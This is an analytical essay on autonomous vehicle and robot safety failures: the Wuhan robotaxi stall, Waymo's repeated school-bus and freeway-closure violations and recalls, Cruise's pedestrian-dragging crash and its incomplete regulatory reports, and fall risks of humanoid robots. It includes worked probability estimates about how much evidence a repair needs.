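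### The mass stoppage in Wuhan

Smith also asked what would have happened if the blackout had taken down the mobile networks, leaving the cars unable to receive any help. Something like this may have happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at about 8.57 p.m. that robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, had stopped in the road, according to Zhang (2026) in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

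Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that one passenger saw an on-screen message saying staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police recorded no injuries.

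The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives a more specific cause: the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. A passenger also recalled a customer service agent blaming a network fault. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. By early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not said what caused the failure or what it had repaired, although its cars had returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. It is therefore impossible to say whether anyone broke a law or whether the same thing could happen again.

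In San Francisco, the cars competed for the same staff, so the trouble built up gradually and most cars got moving again. If the unofficial account of Wuhan is right, the cars there depended on the same connection, and when it failed, they all stopped within a short time, however many staff were available.

Ordinary reliability figures don't show this kind of dependence. Suppose each of 100 cars independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any evening. On average, one car stalls every ten evenings, and two or more stall on the same evening only about once in 200 evenings. Suppose instead that the cars never fail but share a server that fails on one evening in 1,000 and stops them all. The average is still one stalled car every ten evenings, but each failure blocks 100 places at once. A regulator who looks only at the rate of stoppages per car will see no difference between the two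 fleets.

### Asking a company to answer for its fleet

Most traffic rules concern what one vehicle does in one place. They can forbid a car from blocking a junction, but they do not limit how many cars a company may run per member of staff or specify when it should call the cars in. A company could therefore check each car against the traffic code and still miss the conditions that bring the whole fleet to a halt.

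SFMTA wants California to fill this gap by requiring emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. Companies would have to write these plans in consultation with the affected public agencies, test them in joint exercises and revise them as they add cars or districts. They would also have to tell local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages. Koopman told Reuters that after the blackout regulators should demand some proof that the cars can handle a harder case, an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures.

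These proposals demand more than fixing dark signals, but the case for them has since grown stronger. Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came for the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that California's rules do not adequately cover how automated vehicles operate during major incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Some residents wanted Waymo kept off the streets during large events. Smith accepted that as a short-term answer in some situations but not as a permanent one, because people such as hospital staff and night cleaners still have to travel. Lurie instead asked for proof that the fleets can cope with large incidents and for a working manual override, because reports from that night indicated that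 the existing one had not worked as designed.

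## Robotaxis that broke the same rules again after repairs

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Drivers who meet a bus showing these signals must stop and wait until the signals are turned off. This is one of the clearest rules in traffic law. *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) notes that breaking it is a major violation in all 50 states. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, and they passed more after the company repaired the software. In 2026 much the same happened with closed freeway lanes.

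### Two features that were harmless apart

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off on the right. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so other such incidents had probably happened already.

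Waymo gave its explanation in its December recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users will do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. From then on, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car move out of the way, driving past the stop arm.

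This is emergent behaviour inside a single car. Neither the courtesy towards buses nor the new prediction method contained an instruction to pass a stop arm, and the courtesy had caused no known trouble like this before August. An engineer who tested the new method only for the accuracy of its predictions could easily have missed the problem. Testing the whole car in front of a stopped school bus was more likely to reveal it, but only if someone thought to repeat that test after a change unrelated to school buses.

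Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo sent the repair to all 3,067 affected cars. Because the cars share software, one correction can reach all of them within days, whereas a human driver's lesson stays with that driver. The recall came after the repair, on 10 December. For a robotaxi company that owns all its cars, a recall is mostly a report to the regulator about a defect and its remedy, and nobody takes a car to a workshop. NHTSA also does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, as it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution for *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

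The August release may not explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools had counted six since May. That total of 25 is only weak evidence of another cause, because citations and violations are not the same. But any Atlanta incident before the August release must have had another cause.

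In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin district called the software updates "clearly not working as intended". In one case a car had passed the bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district wanted Waymo off the streets from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the station that the November updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers". The district nevertheless recorded at least one more violation after the repair. Wilkins reports that, according to the district's police chief, Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

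### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a robotaxi again passed a school bus that was loading students, during hours when the district had wanted robotaxis kept off the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, reconstructed the event from video in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

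The bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way, and had stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the eastbound side. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them presumably with human drivers.

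The defect in the December recall does not match these events. The Waymo had stopped correctly and was waiting for an answer. According to the NTSB, it left after a person gave the wrong one, and nothing suggests that it was making way for anybody. So the November repair may have done everything Waymo intended, but it did not protect the children at this stop. A legal rule forbids an outcome that a car can cause in several ways, and fixing one of them does not show that the others have been fixed.

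The NTSB has not determined why the assistant answered "No". The cause may have been a poor picture, a hasty glance or something else. The design of the exchange matters more, because one possible mistake is much more dangerous than the other. A wrong "Yes" makes a car wait for a while behind a parked bus, while a wrong "No" can send it past children crossing the road. To use invented numbers, if cars send 500 such prompts a week about buses whose signals are on, and assistants get one in 1,000 wrong, there will be a violation every two weeks on average. If a car needed a "No" from two people before it could move, and their mistakes were independent, the interval would grow to 2,000 weeks. Their mistakes would not be fully independent, since both people would be looking at the same video, but even a modest improvement would justify some extra waiting.

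The conduct of the five human drivers helps Waymo's case a little, because it suggests that humans compare less well with robotaxis than one might suppose, at least on that street that morning. It is not evidence that the company had solved the problem. Two days later, Austin's schools reported another incident, this time with a bus on a special-needs route.

### The federal query of November 2026

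On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), covering 2,895 cars, to assess whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents or whether the repair fell short.

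The repair may have made violations less frequent, even though a majority of the incidents came after it. The recalled software was in broad use for about two months before the repair was complete, whereas almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the nine or so school months that followed, most would have come after the repair, yet the monthly number would have fallen from ten to fewer than three. Districts also look harder for violations once they have been warned, which could raise the later count. But violations did continue after the repair, and a rule without exceptions requires that there be none.

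Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. This is encouraging if true, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera or an officer to record the car and somebody to follow it up. Waymo's recall filing shows that violations can go uncited, because the company found the first known case of the August defect through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation. The number of violations Waymo itself has detected since March would be much better evidence of improvement.

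### Closed lanes on the freeway

Roadworks and police directions are harder for a machine to handle than a school bus, which looks the same every day, because workers and police suspend the ordinary rules on the spot. A crew can put out cones to close a lane that the map shows as open, and may reopen it by morning.

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It then recalled 3,871 cars, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes both episodes.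 In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, said his car sped through a work zone with police in pursuit.

According to the filing, the May incursions happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. The first cause resembles the school-bus defect. In both cases, the software put a sensible aim (not holding up a bus, keeping away from a hazard) ahead of a legal prohibition that should have come first.

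A toy calculation shows why setting the priorities right may not be enough. Imagine that the software compares manoeuvres by adding up penalties, and that a lorry is braking hard ahead. Staying in the lane costs 8 points. Entering the neighbouring lane costs 10 points if that lane is closed and nothing if it is open. When the software puts the probability of a closure at $p$, the expected penalty for entering is $10p$, so the car changes lane whenever

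$$10p < 8, \quad\text{that is, whenever } p < 0.8.$$

A car that estimates a 70 per cent chance that the lane is closed will still drive in. If the engineers double the penalty to 20, the threshold falls to 0.4 and this car stays out. But a car that has barely detected the cones and estimates a 30 per cent chance still enters. Waymo has not described its software in this form, and real planning programs are far more complicated, but the example shows how the two causes joined by "and/or" can depend on each other. Raising the penalty lowers the probability of closure at which the car stays out, but no finite penalty keeps out a car that has failed to detect the closure.

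The June remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance to cars that had entered one. In its first recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) of 17 June, Waymo promised an update once it had deployed a remedy. According to the amended version of 2 July, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last car received the new software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, perhaps because Waymo reopened its freeway routes in stages.

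By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo told NHTSA of 11 such incidents from 1 October onwards, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, another three cars entered lanes that a crew had coned off for roadworks.

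The company intervened in April, June and early November, each time aiming at causes it had found, and each time further incursions followed. The April measures concerned closures and the signs announcing them, but the cars in May drove between cones. The narrower operating conditions in November could work only where somebody knew in advance which lanes would be closed, and a list of planned roadworks doesn't help when a crew starts early or moves its cones.

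### The traffic break and California's ban

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break that the California Highway Patrol was running to remove debris. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more police cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This opens a gap in the traffic further ahead, where officers can clear debris or reach an accident. Several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed back, according to the patrol's account, as reported by the blog Freedom Bunker in *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

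Drivers may normally overtake a slow vehicle in a free lane, and a police car weaving across the road during a traffic break leaves a lane free on one side. Passing it is prohibited because the officer is trying to hold traffic back. Hogan admits that his first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind because an officer swerving with the lights on plainly didn't want anyone to pass. Passing endangers the police cars less than the people further on, who may be standing in the road because they believe nothing is coming.

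California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones with construction workers in them. The department told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures taken after May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets, which California had no power to require.

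### An officer out of sight

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each for 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Recall 26E086000 concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the filings, so for now it is addressing the risk by keeping the cars off freeways.

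Recall 26E087000 stems from a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The most detailed description is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) on AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site with a mocking tone, though Reuters confirms the outline. An officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

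The software probably misjudges how long an officer's order lasts. It may treat "stop" as applying only while the officer is visible and signalling, which works in any test where the officer remains in view. But the order still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer, and it ends when the officer gives a new signal or hands the junction back to the traffic lights. The car therefore has to store the order until there is a reason to drop it. If the officer walks away without waving anyone on, the car also has to work out that the order has lapsed. Drivers do this by glancing at what everyone else is doing.

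Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. The two November filings brought the company's total to at least six recalls in 19 months. The figures for May 2025 come from KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025). Those for the floods come from the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

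| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Incidents behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | hit gates, chains and similar obstacles | 16 collisions from 2022 to 2024, no injuries |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | passed stopped school buses | 12 citations, no collisions |
| May 2026 | more than 3,000 | slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | some cars drove into standing water |
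| June 2026 | 3,871 | entered freeway construction zones | 13 entries in April and May |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes | 11 entries since 1 October |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | moved off against an officer's hand signal | one collision |

Waymo monitors its cars closely, and a firm that looked less carefully would file fewer recalls, so a long list of them does not by itself show that a company is bad. The freeway recalls are worrying, though, because the November recall repeats the June one.

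### How much evidence a repair needs

After a repair, the natural question is how long the cars must behave well before anybody can believe in it. Suppose that a repaired car breaks the rule with probability $p$ at each encounter with a stopped school bus, and that encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters in a row without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

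$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred encounters without a violation show only that the violation rate is probably below 3 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation, or about 47,000 if one violation occurs.

A large fleet can collect that many encounters, but if it met 3,000 stopped school buses a week, 30,000 encounters would take ten weeks of term. Waymo's committee approved the school-bus repair on 30 October 2025, and the first cars had it on 5 November. Any validation before then can hardly have included 30,000 separate encounters on the road, so it presumably relied on simulation and recorded data. These can help check that the car no longer makes the known mistake, but running 100 recorded encounters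 300 times each gives 30,000 results from only about 100 independent situations.

The formula also makes assumptions that favour the company. It assumes that the encounters are varied, although the same car may meet the same bus at the same stop every morning, and that somebody notices every violation. It also applies to only one version of the software, so strictly each release would set the count back to zero. In practice, engineers have to argue that most of the old evidence still applies. That argument failed in August 2025, when a release that changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour created the school-bus defect. A company therefore cannot assume that a clean record carries over to the next version just because the new code is about something else.

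Counting encounters without a violation is even harder for freeway closures, because cars meet them less often than school buses and they vary more. Waymo could not realistically wait for 30,000 of them before asking California to lift the ban. It could stage closures on test tracks, test cars at real ones with a specialist behind the wheel (which the company says it is continuing to do) and explain why the June remedy failed. A good causal explanation can substitute for many encounters without a violation, but after two recalls for entering closed lanes, the DMV has reason to ask for more than an explanation.

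### Fewer crashes as a defence

Waymo also responds that its cars are much safer than human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the company's figures of 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. (Peña's "twelve times fewer" pedestrian crashes is the same 92 per cent figure, since one twelfth is about 8 per cent.) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites Waymo's claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

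The outside evidence is less exact. According to NPR, analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but this compares the company with its own past, not with human drivers. The newspaper also found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Crashes can triple even as the rate drops by a third, if mileage grows four and a half times. These reports make it likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, though the exact margin rests mainly on the company's own figures.

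The claim that the school-bus violations caused no collisions is much weaker evidence of safety. (NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating how a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but that car was not passing a bus.) Austin and Atlanta had documented 25 violations between them. By the same calculation as before, 25 passes without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as 11 per cent. The true rate is surely far lower, because the cars' sensors still detect people in the road, but the lack of collisions adds little support for that conclusion.

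Even a very good average crash rate is almost no evidence of how a fleet handles rare situations. Stopped school buses and coned-off lanes make up a tiny part of two million miles a week, so a fleet could handle them badly for years without any visible effect on its crash rate. The school bus rule also exists so that a child can step into the road without judging the traffic, and a car that passes the stop arm takes away that protection even if it avoids the child.

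A court would not normally accept a good average record as a defence either. A driver who illegally passes a school bus after 30 years without a violation still gets a ticket, and the clean record can at most reduce the penalty. Robotaxi companies face tickets too, and California now has a notice of noncompliance for driverless cars. But Austin's tickets cost $300 each, so the total would have been only $5,700 if all 19 documented violations there had led to one. Fines of that size can do little by themselves.

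The average matters more when officials choose a remedy, and here Waymo has a serious argument. Austin asked it to keep its cars off the road for about eight hours a day. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers would cause ten injuries a year on the affected trips and Waymo's cars two. Keeping the cars away would then add eight injuries a year. If it prevented 20 violations a year, each would need a 40 per cent chance of causing an injury for the ban to prevent as many injuries as it added. That is far higher than the record supports. A city that cared only about the total number of injuries would let the cars drive.

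But Waymo could have reduced the risk without taking all its cars off the road. It could have kept them away from streets with bus stops at the relevant times, or made them wait until they could no longer detect a stop arm, regardless of what a remote assistant answered. Either would have kept most of the benefit and caused some delay. Waymo also weighed the risk itself and declined the district's request, although the risk fell on the children at the bus stops. California's order is closer to a sensible division. It bars Waymo's cars from freeways, where the repairs had failed, and leaves them on ordinary streets, where the case for their average safety does not depend on how they behave among cones at freeway speed.

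## Safe stops that cause harm

People who write rules for machines usually want a machine in trouble to stop. An automated vehicle that cannot continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Industrial machines have an emergency stop, which typically cuts power to the motors. This approach is generally sound, because a machine at rest has no kinetic energy and can't do anything new while people work out what went wrong.

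However, Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not be the least risky option, because the engineering body SAE defines it only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car parked at the kerb meets this definition, but so does one stopped on a railway crossing. The cars that stalled in San Francisco's blackout were not safe for the ambulance behind them. Sometimes a car has to move to reach a safer place, and moving brings its own risks.

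Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), tried to allow for this with five "degraded states". A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. One with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that lost its main driving software altogether stopped in its lane. Separate rules for collisions determined whether the car stopped at once or pulled over. On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it.

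### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise commissioned the consulting firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash from the car's data. It published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9.29 p.m. the empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction towards a crossing on the far side. A pedestrian entered the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table gives times in seconds before and after the Cruise car hit her.

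| Time | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
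| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body resists the movement | |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotations trigger a degraded state | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and its figures for human reaction times support this. It is less convincing when it adds that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan striking her. By its own calculation, the car could have avoided her completely by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between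 them, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way.

The worse failure came after the first stop. When the car hit something, the software chose between an emergency stop, in which the car stays put, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it moves to the edge of the road. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. By then the software no longer recognised the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference, because it treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person. However, it got her position wrong. It located impacts using tracking data from the moment before, and she was so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact, which called for a milder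 response than a frontal one, and the car pulled over.

This required another error. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software did not register this and searched for a better place to stop. With the correct label, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the map error, the parts seem to have worked as their designers intended, so the dragging was emergent, like the school-bus violations. A search for broken components would not have revealed the risk in advance.

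The car's remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving again after pausing for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that after hitting what might have been a person, the car should have waited for the staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a companion paper, adds that waiting would have prevented the dragging.

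Cars that wait after a collision block traffic, and Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise strandings influenced the design. But this was the first time in over five million miles that a Cruise car had been involved in injuring a pedestrian. Even if harmless bumps made cars wait a hundred times as often, there would be only one wait in 50,000 miles. Such collisions also happen at different times, so they would not overwhelm the staff as the blackout did.

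The car could have dragged her up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier because her legs held back a wheel and the software reacted to the mismatch with the other wheels. After the impact, the car never identified a person underneath it, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The police cited both the pedestrian and the Nissan's driver, who had fled, and considered the driver most at fault. Cruise's legal trouble came mostly from what it told regulators afterwards.

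By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with NHTSA and California's DMV that day, Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. Quinn Emanuel concludes that poor internet connections probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing the video properly. City transport, police and fire officials saw it and discussed the dragging with Cruise, and NHTSA received a copy within hours. But the written reports that Cruise had to send NHTSA after one day and after ten days both left out the dragging. Cruise first included it in a report on 2 November, after the DMV had suspended its driverless permits.

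Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The finding on intent now looks weaker, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge as long as the company keeps to its terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

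NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty, and Cruise amended four of its crash reports. The company also had to submit a plan to improve its reporting and accept at least two years of closer oversight, including reports on its software updates and on traffic violations by its cars.

These two penalties, totalling $2 million, were for inaccurate or incomplete reports, not for pulling over with a person under the car. An honest report on 3 October might have protected other people, since Cruise's driverless cars kept running in California for another three weeks, presumably with the same collision response. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". The company did not recall its 950 cars to update their software until a month after the crash, as Newsday reports.

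### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power is a suitable way to stop a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can topple a humanoid and may do more harm than the hazard that prompted it. A study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE considers falls the main safety problem, according to MIT Technology Review.

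A rough calculation shows how hard such a robot could hit someone. Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* expects working humanoids to weigh over 100 kilograms and stand about six feet tall, or 1.83 metres. If the robot tips over like a stiff, uniform rod of length $L$ pivoting at its feet, conservation of energy gives the speed of its head when it reaches the floor:

$$v=\sqrt{3gL}=\sqrt{3\times 9.8\times 1.83}\approx 7.3\ \text{m/s},$$

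or about 26 kilometres an hour. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds. Research cited by Exponent puts the time that attentive drivers need to respond to an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, so a worker next to the robot might barely have started to step back. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which makes the fall less violent.

Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for its four-legged RBQ, lists a low battery among the reasons the robot may stop or cut motor power without anyone pressing a button. According to the manual, users should allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground, and possibly more on a slope.

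Safety standards do not yet fully cover balancing robots in industry. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated an earlier document that limits force and pressure when robots touch people, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Limits on how hard an arm may press on someone do little to protect them from the whole machine falling on them. A speaker quoted by Tech Briefs also said that existing standards, including ISO 10218, do not cover the safety of humanoids.

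ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication in mid-2028. A project to adopt it as a European standard started in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

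Instead of losing power at once, a humanoid robot could crouch first, so that it has less far to fall. Machine builders already use a related method, the Category 1 stop, which cuts power to the motors only after the machine has come to rest. A humanoid could stop its arms first, so that they no longer push or grip, and switch off its legs once it is down. But crouching needs working motors and balance software, and somebody may have pressed the stop button because one of these had failed. The robot could also crouch onto a person who has fallen beside it. Synapticon's *Safety for Humanoid Robots* proposes a separate safety system that keeps stabilising the robot even if the power or the main AI fails. Synapticon sells this technology, so buyers should ask for independent tests.

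Keeping people at a distance works even when the balance software fails. The distance has to cover the robot's height plus however far it travels before it falls. For a six-foot humanoid with the RBQ's one-metre stopping distance, that is about 2.8 metres in every direction, or a circle of 25 square metres. A factory can fence off that much space, but then nobody can work beside the robot. The speaker in Tech Briefs said that existing mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is valuable because it can touch things. Agility wants its humanoid Digit to work with people, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks engineers still have problems to solve before people can safely be near walking two-legged robots. The fence is probably the better choice until someone has shown that a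 crouch works after realistic failures.

### Naming an action or a result

Regulators have good reason to prefer rules that require a specific action, such as "pull over" or "cut the power", to rules that require a result, such as "do not endanger anyone". An inspector can verify that a robot follows the first kind of rule, for example by pressing the stop button and timing how long the motors take to lose power, and the answer will be much the same in any building. No set of tests can show that a robot will always avoid endangering anyone, because that depends on people and objects that were not there during the tests.

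An action produces the desired result only under certain conditions. Cutting the power makes a machine safe if the machine is stable without power. Nobody needed to state that condition for an arm bolted to the floor, but a robot that has to balance can fall when it loses power. Pulling over makes a car safer if nobody is underneath it. A compliance check of the Cruise car's log might have found nothing wrong with the manoeuvre itself, since the software registered a side impact and the car responded as its designers had specified.

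Cruise's dealings with regulators went wrong in a similar way. Its staff assumed that playing the video would be enough for officials to know what had happened, but a poor internet connection prevented that.

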